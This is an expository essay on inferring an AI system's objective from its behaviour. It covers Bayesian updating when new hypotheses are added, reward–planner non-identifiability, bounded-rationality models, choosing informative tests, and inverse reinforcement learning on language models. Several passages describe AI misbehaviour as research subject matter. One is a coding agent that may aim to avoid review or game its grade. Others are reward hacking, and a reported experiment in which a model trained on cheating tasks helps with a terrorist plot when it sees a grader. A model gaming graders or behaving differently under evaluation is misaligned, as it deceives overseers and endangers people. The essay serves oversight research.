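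### When new hypotheses keep coming

If an observer's initial list of hypotheses includes the true one, and they give it a positive prior, then with probability one their predictions approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether this still holds if the true hypothesis is added late and others keep being added after it. It does if the additions eventually stop, but otherwise predictions made using Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal for adding hypotheses can fail to approach the true probabilities.

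The silent version fails easily because it doesn't limit the posterior of a new hypothesis. Suppose a system takes a shortcut in one task out of ten, and the observer's list already includes this true hypothesis. Every so often, someone adds the hypothesis that the system will certainly take a shortcut in the next task, and the observer gives it a posterior of 0.2. Each time, the observer expects a shortcut with a probability of at least 0.2, so their predictions never settle at 0.1.

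The hybrid version seems safer if the catch-all has a definite prior, because new hypotheses then have to share a limited supply. The philosopher John Earman even worried that the supply would shrink until late theories stood no chance. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new hypothesis takes half of what is left, the tenth gets a prior of only about 0.0001. (Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this worry by leaving the catch-all's prior indefinite.)

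Sterkenburg and de Heide found the opposite danger. Suppose a system chooses between two tools with equal probability, and every hypothesis on the list gave each of its last 15 choices a probability of one half. The observer then adds the tenth new hypothesis, under which the system was certain to make exactly the choices it has made so far. Those 15 choices raise its odds against the other hypotheses by a factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which lifts its probability from 0.0001 to at least 0.76. If it also gives the first tool a probability of 0.9 on the next choice, the observer will give that tool a probability of at least 0.8, when the true figure is 0.5.

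The hypothesis soon loses its lead, but by then another can replace it. Each successor has half the prior of the one before, so it needs only one more observation to gain the same advantage. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that with a suitable stream of such hypotheses, the observer's predictions are certain not to converge, even though the true hypothesis is on the list and keeps its share of the prior.

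Their repair is to stop new hypotheses from gaining probability by fitting old data. A new hypothesis still takes its prior from the limited probability reserved for the catch-all, but its likelihood for the data already seen is set to the probability that the observer's own predictions gave those data at the time. For the coding agent's log, that is 0.00078, the average of 0.001 and 0.0005 weighted by the two priors. The new hypothesis's posterior therefore equals its prior when it joins, as in the last column of the table. With a catch-all of 0.1, all future additions together can reduce an old hypothesis's probability by at most a tenth, so the true hypothesis always keeps enough probability to prevail eventually.

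Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that under this rule, once someone proposes the true hypothesis, the observer's predictions of the next outcome converge on the true probabilities with probability one. They suspect that the same holds for predictions about the whole future but did not prove it. The theorem does not establish how long convergence takes. It also covers only predictions, so the observer still could not tell apart two objectives that always lead to the same behaviour.

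The counterexample depends on an investigator who keeps adding overfitted hypotheses forever, even when the existing ones predict well. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that real investigators usually look for a new hypothesis only when the old ones fit badly. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.59 for an observer who has a few logs and one hypothesis added later. The concern about tailoring is a better reason, since it also applies to small samples.

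### Do the old ratios have to stay fixed?

Wenmackers and Romeijn's second rule is a form of reverse Bayesianism, a principle that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. It holds that becoming aware of a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones.

In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples to the rule, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two of them are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less probable relative to an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in the setting Wenmackers and Romeijn consider, where the hypotheses are mutually exclusive theories.

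That setting covers much of Bayesian model selection. But observers often want to report on broader categories, and the ratios between those do change. Suppose random movement has a prior of one half and each corner has a quarter. After the moves right, right, up and down, the probability that the robot has a goal is 0.21. The observer then adds the coffee errand with a prior of 0.05, taken in proportion from the other hypotheses. The odds between corner A and random movement stay the same, but the probability that the robot has a goal rises to 0.77.

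It can also be unclear which ratio to keep. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) compares two cases with the same formal structure. In one, you hear singing in the shower of a shared flat and think it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then you realise there may be a second tenant. The landlord and Bob should stay equally probable, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises. In the other case, a fair coin is about to land, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equally probable, so the probability of a lion falls.

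No formal rule about ratios can give the right answer in both cases, because the starting probabilities are identical. Mahtani concludes that the answer depends on attitudes you already had towards possibilities you had not consciously considered. The same problem arises for an observer of a delivery robot who gives charging and delivering to the depot equal probability, then learns of a second depot. If the two depots are separate rivals to charging, all three objectives might get 1/3, which raises the probability of delivery to 2/3. If they are two ways of making a delivery, delivery stays at 1/2 and each depot gets 1/4. Knowing how often robots of this kind charge and deliver would help the observer choose between these assignments, but the list of objectives alone is not enough.

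Pettigrew thinks rationality constrains very little how an observer responds to thinking of a new possibility. He took six standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule and applied them to new possibilities instead of new evidence. Two impose no constraint, because the old probabilities don't cover how awareness might grow. Two require only that the old probabilities be an average of the ones the observer might adopt later, which still permits bizarre responses. The last two would keep the old probabilities fixed whenever a new idea subdivides an old possibility, but impose no constraint when it adds a possibility outside the old list.

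Pettigrew thinks it is too strict to keep the probabilities fixed. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You may reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. In Pettigrew's view, learning of a new possibility can make people stop trusting their old prior. They may then set new priors over the longer list and update on all their evidence.

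For the coding agent, an observer who starts again with equal priors for the three objectives assigns a posterior of 0.93 to avoiding review. The same log can lead to a posterior of 0.05, 0.59 or 0.93, depending on how the observer treats the new hypothesis. All three observers agree that the log is 20 times as probable under the objective of avoiding review as under the objective of passing the tests. They should report that factor and their prior, and say whether they thought of the hypothesis before or after reading the log.

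### Extending the list automatically

A computer can also propose the missing hypotheses. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a method for inferring an agent's mental states, such as its goals and beliefs, without a predefined list of possibilities. The method proposes a model of the agent and uses it to infer the agent's mental states from its behaviour. It then adjusts the model based on the question and the results, and repeats. It also has to identify the relevant moments in the agent's history.

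The aim is a model that supports a confident answer, but confidence is weak evidence that the list of candidate objectives is complete. The food inspector was almost certain about the kitchen before she thought of the test strips. An observer who uses such a method should also check whether the final model predicts behaviour that was not used to build it.

Automatic proposals make Sterkenburg and de Heide's endless stream of overfitted hypotheses more realistic, because a program can produce thousands of hypotheses after seeing the data with little effort. They also make tailoring easier to measure. The observer can simulate 100 logs from an agent whose only objective is to pass the tests, and run the program on each. A 20-fold improvement in fit on the real log is weak evidence if the program finds a new objective that fits at least 20 times better in 30 of the simulated logs, but should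 be taken seriously if it finds one in none of them.

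## Can behaviour single out the objective, and which observations help most?

Behaviour may fail to identify the true objective even if it is among the candidates and the observer can watch indefinitely. Two hypotheses are non-identifiable if no amount of data of the available kind can distinguish them. How much non-identifiability matters depends on its cause.

Different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Suppose the robot on the five-by-five board also gains 2 for each column it moves to the right and loses 2 for each column it moves to the left. Corner A is three columns to the right of cell 1, so every route from cell 1 to A earns 6 extra, however long it is. The extra reward makes no move more attractive than another, so the Boltzmann-rational action probabilities stay exactly the same in every cell. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational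 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several studies of this ambiguity, including one by Skalse and colleagues (2023), and note that it remains even with a very large number of demonstrations. The ambiguity doesn't harm predictions as long as the robot stays on this board.

Some objectives produce the same behaviour in the situations the observer has seen but different behaviour in others. In *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making without Complete State Specification*, Unhelkar and Shah (2018) imagine two passengers on a railway line with the city centre in the middle. Alice travels from one end of the line to her work at the other. Bob makes the same trip, but he aims first for the centre and then for the final station, so their records are identical. Unhelkar and Shah propose asking each passenger whether their aim can change at a given station. Watching each of them start one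 stop from the final station would also help, since Alice would go straight there and Bob would go to the centre first. For an AI system, this second method has the advantage of not relying on the system to answer truthfully.

The ambiguity is hardest to remove when the observer doesn't know the planner. A robot that always heads for A may receive −1 per move until it gets there and seek the highest total. Or it may receive +1 per move and seek the lowest total, so its reward function favours staying away from A but it plans as badly as possible. Either way, it makes the same moves from every cell of every board.

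### Splitting behaviour into an objective and a planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong show how general this problem is. They write about an AI system that infers a person's preferences, but the same mathematics applies when a person observes an AI system. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the policy perfectly, so more observations would not help. A planner $p$ is a function that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy, and the pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

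Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. This is a serious problem for anyone acting on the inferred objective. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

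A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by its description length, and construct three pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follow the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the system takes, 0 for any other |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the system takes, 0 for any other |

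None of these says anything useful about an objective. But a short program can turn any fitting pair into each of them, by applying the planner to the reward function and inserting the resulting policy into the table. If $K$ stands for description length and $c$ for the length of that program, then

$$K(\text{pair in the table}) \le K(\text{shortest fitting pair}) + c$$

All fitting pairs give the observed policy the same probability, so their relative posterior probabilities depend only on the prior. Suppose $c$ is 20 bits and the intended pair is 100 bits longer than the shortest one. A prior that halves with each extra bit makes every pair in the table at least $2^{80}$ times as probable as the intended one. Such a prior also hardly distinguishes an objective from its exact opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function, as with the robot that is bad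 at avoiding A, takes only a few bits.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove these results for any programming language in which the conversions are short. They only conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the shortest one. Their main argument for this is that a realistic account of a person has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person may change their mind. Picking one account therefore requires information that the policy doesn't contain.

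The conjecture looks false for the robot on the board. "Take the shortest route to A" is probably close to the shortest description of its policy, and the pairs in the table would have to include that description plus some extra bits. The intended pair could then be a few bits shorter than those pairs, although the reversed pair would be only slightly longer than the intended one. The conjecture is more plausible for a language model with thousands of learned habits.

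### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Assuming that people choose optimally apart from random noise is too strong, and a preference for simple explanations is too weak on its own. They hope that a few modest assumptions between these extremes would let an observer infer the rest from data.

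The Boltzmann formula with a positive α assumes that the system takes better actions more often than worse ones. Few people would object to this assumption for a system trained to be competent, and it excludes both the reversed robot and planners that ignore the reward. It doesn't exclude a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the system does, so an observer also needs a prior that makes this function unlikely, for example one that favours reward functions with few rewarded states.

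An observer of an AI system can sometimes rely on a weaker assumption about planning, that extra thinking generally helps a system pursue its objective. Developers can often give the same system more time to think. If the extra time gets the robot to A more reliably, then under this assumption reaching A is a more likely objective than avoiding it. This doesn't refute Mindermann and Armstrong, since the reversed pair still fits if one treats thinking time as part of the state. But the reversed planner must then get worse at its task the longer it thinks.

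Their result also covers only evidence from behaviour. Someone who can read the code of a chess program may find a search procedure and a separate rule for scoring positions, which settles the question. Neural networks rarely have such clearly separate parts, but their weights and training history still provide evidence that a record of actions does not contain.

For forecasting, the choice between pairs of planner and reward function that fit the behaviour often doesn't matter, because they all predict the same actions while the planner stays the same. The choice matters if the system becomes more capable, or if somebody gives the inferred reward function to a better planner. If that function gives a reward of 1 for whatever the old system did, the better planner would repeat the old system's mistakes.

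### Is a goal plus noise the right kind of model?

An observer who insists on a sensible planner can still infer a useless reward function. Many habits, biases and limits shape human behaviour, and the most accurate model of a person would represent them directly. If the observer requires every model to include a reward function but lets that function be very flexible, the best-fitting model may use a reward like "1 if this is what the person would usually do here". Such a model predicts the person's mistakes as well as their successes, so it fits better than any model in which the person pursues a real goal with random errors, and more data widens the gap.

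The argument is weaker when data are sparse. Suppose the goal-plus-noise model loses 0.1 bits of predictive accuracy per action because it ignores the system's habits, and that describing those habits takes 200 bits. A model that also describes the habits does better overall only after 2,000 actions. An observer who has seen 50 actions should prefer the simpler model, but shouldn't conclude that the system is as simple as the model.

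The argument applies to some trained AI systems more than others. A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions has a goal and a limited planner. Language model agents learn from human text and many kinds of training tasks, and their errors have patterns, such as GPT-OSS-20B's detours to the useless key. A model that listed these habits would predict such an agent better than one that assumed a goal plus noise.

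A partial remedy is to learn how the environment works from data that contain no actions, then hold that part of the model fixed. The model can then no longer fit an action by misdescribing the environment, but errors in planning can still end up in the inferred reward function.

### How a wrong planner misleads the observer

A set of hypotheses is misspecified if it doesn't contain the truth. If every hypothesis assumes the wrong planner, the observer can become nearly certain of the wrong objective. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, Owain Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 that assuming errors are random noise can lead to this mistake with people, whose errors are systematic.

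Delay is a simple case. Suppose an agent could write up its results in any of nine work sessions. It does other things in the first eight and writes the report in the last.

| Hypothesis | Chance of writing in each of sessions 1–8 | Chance in session 9 | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't value the report | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.043 |
| Values it and starts promptly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.000002 |
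| Values it and puts it off | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.387 |

An observer who considers only the first two rows concludes, at odds of about 21,000 to 1, that the agent doesn't value a report it has just finished. With the third row included, the record is nine times as probable if the agent values the report as it is if the agent doesn't. Evans and colleagues' method infers an agent's preferences together with biases of this kind.

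In a long task, small errors in the planner can add up across steps and outweigh the one step that reveals the objective. Suppose an agent runs tests for 99 steps and then publishes a software package, which was its objective all along. The hypothesis that it likes running tests gives each of the first 99 steps a probability of 0.99 and the last step 0.01. The true objective, combined with a slightly wrong planner, gives every step a probability of 0.9. The Bayes factor then favours the wrong objective by about 139 to 1. If the planner gave every step 0.99, the Bayes factor would favour the true objective by 99 to 1.

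### Building limits into the planner

An observer can model what causes a system's mistakes instead of treating them as noise. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that a system searches for a good action but stops when it runs out of computation. For example, an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. In a maze where the orange star is harder to find, but no further away than before, the agent goes to the blue one. A limited search explains both choices, but a perfect planner would not make both, whatever its fixed preference.

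The budget $\beta$ is unknown and may vary, so the observer averages over it:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \sum_{\beta} P(\beta)\, P(a \mid s, R, \beta)$$

Many search methods can stop at any point and return their best answer so far, so one long run also gives the answers for all the shorter budgets. This avoids running a separate search for each budget, which would be slow.

In a simulated maze with five exits, Jacob and colleagues generated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Their model predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the agents' planning budgets almost perfectly. This was a best case, because their own planner had generated the data. On human chess games, the model predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves, less than one percentage point more than a rival search model. The inferred budgets rose with the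 players' ratings and with the time available, which suggests that they measure something real. In a game where people described colours to each other, the model was no clear improvement.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent as a planner that searches for a while, carries out a partial plan and then searches again. In one maze, an agent walks towards one door and then turns back to fetch a second key that it needs to reach a blue gem. As soon as the agent turns back, people judge that its goal is the blue gem, and so does this model. A Boltzmann model still rates a yellow gem as more likely, because it assumes random noise in the agent's actions, which makes the agent fairly likely to undo its moves. Over ten paths, the limited-search model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average judgments of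 eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on agents that planned differently from the way it assumed. In a game of building words from blocks, the method ranked the true word first in 87 per cent of cases after seeing three quarters of the actions. This fell to 43 per cent when the agents used a much cruder estimate of their distance from the goal. For five people, whose way of planning was unknown, it was 73 per cent. An explicit model of an agent's planning limits can therefore be useful without being exactly right, but some errors in it halve the method's accuracy.

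One can also learn the planner from examples. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) train a separate model to imitate the system's behaviour for each candidate goal, then check which model best matches a new sequence of actions. In their test of biased behaviour, an agent started equally far from two goals, one above and to the right, the other below and to the right. It always went up first when heading for the upper goal and right first when heading for the lower one. A first step to the right therefore revealed the lower goal, although it was an equally good step towards either.

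Elhadad and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which falls with both missed and false identifications and is 1 when there are none. After 20 to 40 per cent of the path, GRAIL scored 1.0, while a rival method that learned the value of each move from rewards scored between 0.3 and 0.5. When the agents took optimal routes, the rival was slightly better at first. For two goals and a tenth of the path, it scored 0.80 and GRAIL scored at most 0.73.

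GRAIL needs examples of the system pursuing each candidate goal, labelled with that goal. The labels let it avoid Mindermann and Armstrong's problem because they provide the link between objective and behaviour, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A developer could create such examples by training similar systems on known goals, but the observer would then have to assume that the unknown system errs in the same way as those systems.

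### Choosing the next observation

When a few more observations are affordable, the observer can choose them to be informative. The usual measure is expected information gain. It starts from entropy, $H = -\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h)$, which expresses the observer's uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely objectives have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected gain from a test is the present entropy minus the average entropy afterwards, over all possible results $o$:

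$$\text{gain} = H(\text{now}) - \sum_o P(o)\, H(\text{after } o)$$

Suppose a coding agent's objective is equally likely to be completing the task or getting a good grade, and an observer can run only one of two tests. The first test is an ordinary task that the agent knows nobody will grade, and taking a shortcut would be evidence that its objective is the grade. The second test gives the agent a chance to change its own grade, and doing so would be evidence for the same objective.

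| | Ungraded task | Chance to change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the telling result if the objective is the grade | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of it if the objective is the task | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Posterior for the grade after the telling result | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Posterior for the grade otherwise | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Expected gain | 0.147 bits | 0.048 bits |

Catching the agent changing its grade would be far stronger evidence than catching it taking a shortcut. But the second test will catch a grade change only about once in twenty attempts, and its usual result provides almost no information. The ungraded task is about three times as informative on average. If the observer began with a probability of only 0.01 that the grade was the agent's objective, the ungraded task would be only about one and a half times as informative, so the observer should recalculate the expected gains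 as evidence comes in. A cheaper test may also be better than a more informative one if the observer can repeat it many times for the same money.

The calculation covers only the listed objectives. If they all predict the same result for a test, its expected gain is zero, even though a different result would show that the list is incomplete. An observer who doubts the list should reserve some tests for situations unlike any tried before.

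Choosing useful observations also requires a realistic estimate of the observer's uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues chose starting positions for new demonstrations in small gridworlds by how much each would reveal about the reward function. Their method chose nearly as well as one based on the exact posterior. An earlier method, AVRIL, stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. Its posteriors were overconfident, and its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward only 52 per cent of the time. An overconfident method underestimates how much new demonstrations could reveal, so it is less likely to choose the ones that would correct its errors. In a simulated spacecraft landing, choosing demonstrations with the new method led to much better learning than choosing them at random.

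Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on binary search, which uses questions that split the remaining candidates evenly. They proved that, under suitable conditions, their method converges exponentially fast in the number of observations. If each answer reliably removes half of the candidates, twenty questions are enough for a million. In practice, actions are noisy and there may be no available situation that divides the candidates evenly, so an observer will need more than twenty.

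### Changing the environment

A new environment can separate reward functions that no new starting position could. Suppose the left and right edges of the robot's board join up, so that moving right from the last column leads to the first. The robot that gains 2 for each column it moves to the right can now circle forever, with a net gain of 1 per move after the usual penalty. A robot rewarded only for reaching A will still go there. The new board therefore separates two reward functions that led to identical behaviour on the old one.

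According to Mindermann and Armstrong's summary, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour in a class of environments that includes every possible rule for how actions change the state. The observer can then identify the reward function except for an added constant and a positive multiplier, neither of which changes any optimal choice in this setting.

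The result holds only for a system that makes no mistakes, keeps the same reward function in every environment and never treats a test differently from real use. It therefore doesn't help when the planner is unknown, since the robot that is bad at avoiding A matches the ordinary robot on the joined board too. No one can build every environment for a deployed system either. In practice, it helps to change what actions lead to, as well as where the system starts. If an agent takes a shortcut that saves time, the observer can make the shortcut slower and see whether the agent still takes it.

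Objectives with memory make it harder to choose tests, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Shehab and colleagues address this in their 2026 work on reward machines without known labels. Their method samples the machines that fit the data so far and searches for two histories that end in the same place. Ideally, the two histories lead to the same memory state in half of the sampled machines and to different states in the other half. If the system then acts differently after the two histories, every machine that put them in the same memory state is wrong. If it acts the same, the result rules out none of them, because different memory states can lead to the same action.

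In one test, a robot on a 16-cell grid repeatedly picked something up in one corner and delivered it to another while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 machines fitted its behaviour after histories of up to three steps. The method kept 10,000 of them and checked up to 250 pairs of histories for each further step. In all 15 trials with samples of 100 machines, it had found the true machine, apart from the names of its parts, by the time the histories reached 12 steps. Randomly chosen pairs had ruled out almost no machines by 20 steps.

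In a second test, a robot patrolled four rooms, and 1,152 candidate machines fitted the data at the start. Once the histories reached a length of 13, the method had found the true machine in about 97 per cent of trials, while random choice left 378 candidates on average. The method used 292,000 informative pairs of histories, compared with 414 million for an exhaustive search of much shorter histories.

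Shehab and colleagues assume that the observer can look up the system's exact action probabilities after any history. Nobody can do this for an animal. The assumption is more realistic for a language model whose weights are available, because the observer can calculate the probability of a given reply to a given text. But the observer still has to write a convincing history, and a model's action in a long task may consist of thousands of words.

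### What training makes likely

If several objectives fit the behaviour equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior, and the way an AI system was trained is a good source for that prior. The prior should include objectives other than pursuing whatever the training rewarded, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, discussed next, shows one reason why.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that spread during training even though the reward doesn't target them. It uses the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes gene frequencies. Suppose training rewards only correct answers, and a fifth of a model's answers are cheerful. Suppose also that cheerful answers are correct 60 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent. If each round of training scales each kind's share in proportion to its average reward, the cheerful share rises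 to 23 per cent after one round and 61 per cent after ten. An observer might then mistake cheerfulness for one of the model's objectives.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on several training pipelines. One such pressure may come from the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

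A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that reward-seeking starts out a thousand times less common than habits that each work in a single environment, that every success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.05, and that training lasts 200 steps. With one environment, both kinds of strategy succeed 200 times and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. If the steps are split evenly across ten environments, each habit succeeds only 20 times while reward-seeking still succeeds 200 times, so the odds become about 6.5 to 1 in favour of reward-seeking. Two systems could therefore behave identically in the few situations an observer has seen, yet their prior odds of reward-seeking could differ by a factor of 6,500 because they were trained on different numbers of environments.

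Such calculations give a prior that depends on assumptions about where training starts. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine what it learns. If two objectives always produce the same behaviour, training that rewards only behaviour cannot favour either, so which one the model learns must depend on its starting point or on how easily it learns each one.

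Knowledge of training can also suggest which test to run. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The model's training gave a clear reason to add a grader to the test, which someone who knew only its ordinary behaviour would have had little reason to do.

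## What has been learned from applying these methods to language models?

When a language model writes one reply to one prompt, an observer can treat the whole reply as a single action. There are no later steps, so the action's value equals its reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used this simplification to apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models with up to eight billion parameters.

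Their data were pairs of short completions of the same prompt. One completion came from a model after reinforcement learning had trained it to avoid toxic text, and the other from the same model before that training. A toxicity classifier supplied the training reward, so the researchers knew the true objective. The inferred reward for a completion $o$ is linear:

$$R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o)$$

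The features $\phi(o)$ are averages of the language model's internal activity over the text. They stay fixed, and the observer infers only the weights θ, each with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The likelihood treats each pair as if the trained model had chosen its own completion $o^+$ over the untrained model's $o^-$:

$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\big)}$$

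This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. The exact posterior has no simple form, so Bou and colleagues approximated it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, helpfulness | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, toxicity | 75.2% | 77.3% |
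| Cohen's d, toxic against other text | 1.325 | 1.821 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior covariance, toxicity | −897 | −1,285 |

A randomly chosen non-toxic text received a higher reward than a toxic one about 83 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The method therefore recovered much of a known objective, although for helpfulness, using a model eight times as large brought almost no improvement.

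Bou and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.053 for calibration, which is hard to reconcile with 24.8 per cent of pairs being ranked wrongly. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and every wrongly ranked pair has a squared error above 0.25, so the score must be above 0.062. They may have calculated it after rescaling the probabilities, or on different pairs.

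### What five rounds of updating changed

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior in one batch as in five rounds, because the same likelihoods multiply the same prior:

$$P(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_5) \propto P(\theta)\,\prod_{k=1}^{5} P(D_k \mid \theta)$$

For the smaller model, the log-determinant of the posterior covariance was −196 after one round and −897 after five. The posterior has a separate bell curve for each weight, so this number is the sum of the log variances, and a lower value means a narrower posterior. Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updating removed ambiguity about the reward. Exact updating cannot do that, so the gap must come from how they ran the calculation.

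The gap may come from the training settings. Each fit runs for 3,000 optimisation steps, so five rounds get 15,000. If 3,000 steps are too few, a single fit stops before the bell curves have narrowed fully. The single fit may also have used fewer pairs, but the paper doesn't specify. The approximation is a less likely cause, because if the likelihood were bell-shaped, the approximate widths would be the same in one batch as in five rounds. The real likelihood has a somewhat different shape, so the approximation could still explain part of the gap. Running a single fit on all the pairs for 15,000 steps would show how much of the gap remains when the steps and data are matched.

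The gap is also smaller than it looks. If the features are the model's full internal state, there are 2,048 weights, and a difference of 701 in the log-determinant means that the typical variance fell by 29 per cent. The number of weights also undermines Bou and colleagues' use of the larger model's log-determinant of −1,285 as evidence that its reward is easier to identify. That model has 4,096 weights, so its average log variance is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

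Bou and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to train new models. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. This training used only the posterior average for each weight, so the posterior's width did not directly affect it. The later rewards worked better because they used better estimates of the weights, which a single longer fit might also have produced.

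The variance of the inferred reward also helped detect texts into which Bou and colleagues had inserted irrelevant keywords, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The toxicity classifier reached at most 0.58. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, but this follows almost directly from the mathematics, since the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features. The variance can therefore indicate that a text is unusual, but not that the form of the reward is wrong.

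A narrow posterior can't show that the assumed form of the objective is right. In the example of graded and ungraded work, an observer who assumed a single tendency would estimate it at 0.80 ± 0.013 after 1,000 runs, even if the system did all the graded tasks properly and only 60 per cent of the others. Bou and colleagues' reward depends only on the completion, so no choice of weights can express an objective such as answering the question in the prompt. They could easily have tested some alternatives. Their fitting procedure maximises a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, so they could have compared that bound across several forms of reward. This would be only a rough kind of model selection, because the bound may be tighter for some forms than for others.

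### Explaining a change in behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a language model before and after training, but with a much more flexible reward. They start from a standard result about training that maximises a reward while penalising drift from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\pi_E$ the trained one, the probability of a reply $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

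$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\,\exp(R(x,\tau)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose training raises one reply's probability from 0.05 to 0.20 and leaves another's unchanged. With β at 1, the reward of the first must be higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible reply. Beigi and colleagues avoid calculating it by training a neural network to pick out the trained model's reply from a set that also contains four replies from the original model. The network's score for each reply then serves as the reward.

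They tested this on models trained with five known reward functions. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When they trained new models on the inferred rewards, a judge preferred the new models' replies to those of the original trained models 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean the two were equally good. The correlation rose with the amount of data, from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000.

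A good fit is weak evidence that a language model has an objective, because some reward will fit any two policies that can produce the same replies. The logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give each reply always fits, much like Mindermann and Armstrong's reward of 1 for whatever the system does. The formula was justified in these tests because the researchers knew that training had maximised a reward. For a model with an unknown history, the method can show how its behaviour changed but not whether an objective explains the change.

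Beigi and colleagues split the inferred reward into features that people can interpret. In a model with a bias towards long answers, they found 22 suspicious features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. Across three kinds of reward hacking, these features detected hacked replies with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. But finding them took 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so the method is of limited use for an exploit nobody has noticed yet.

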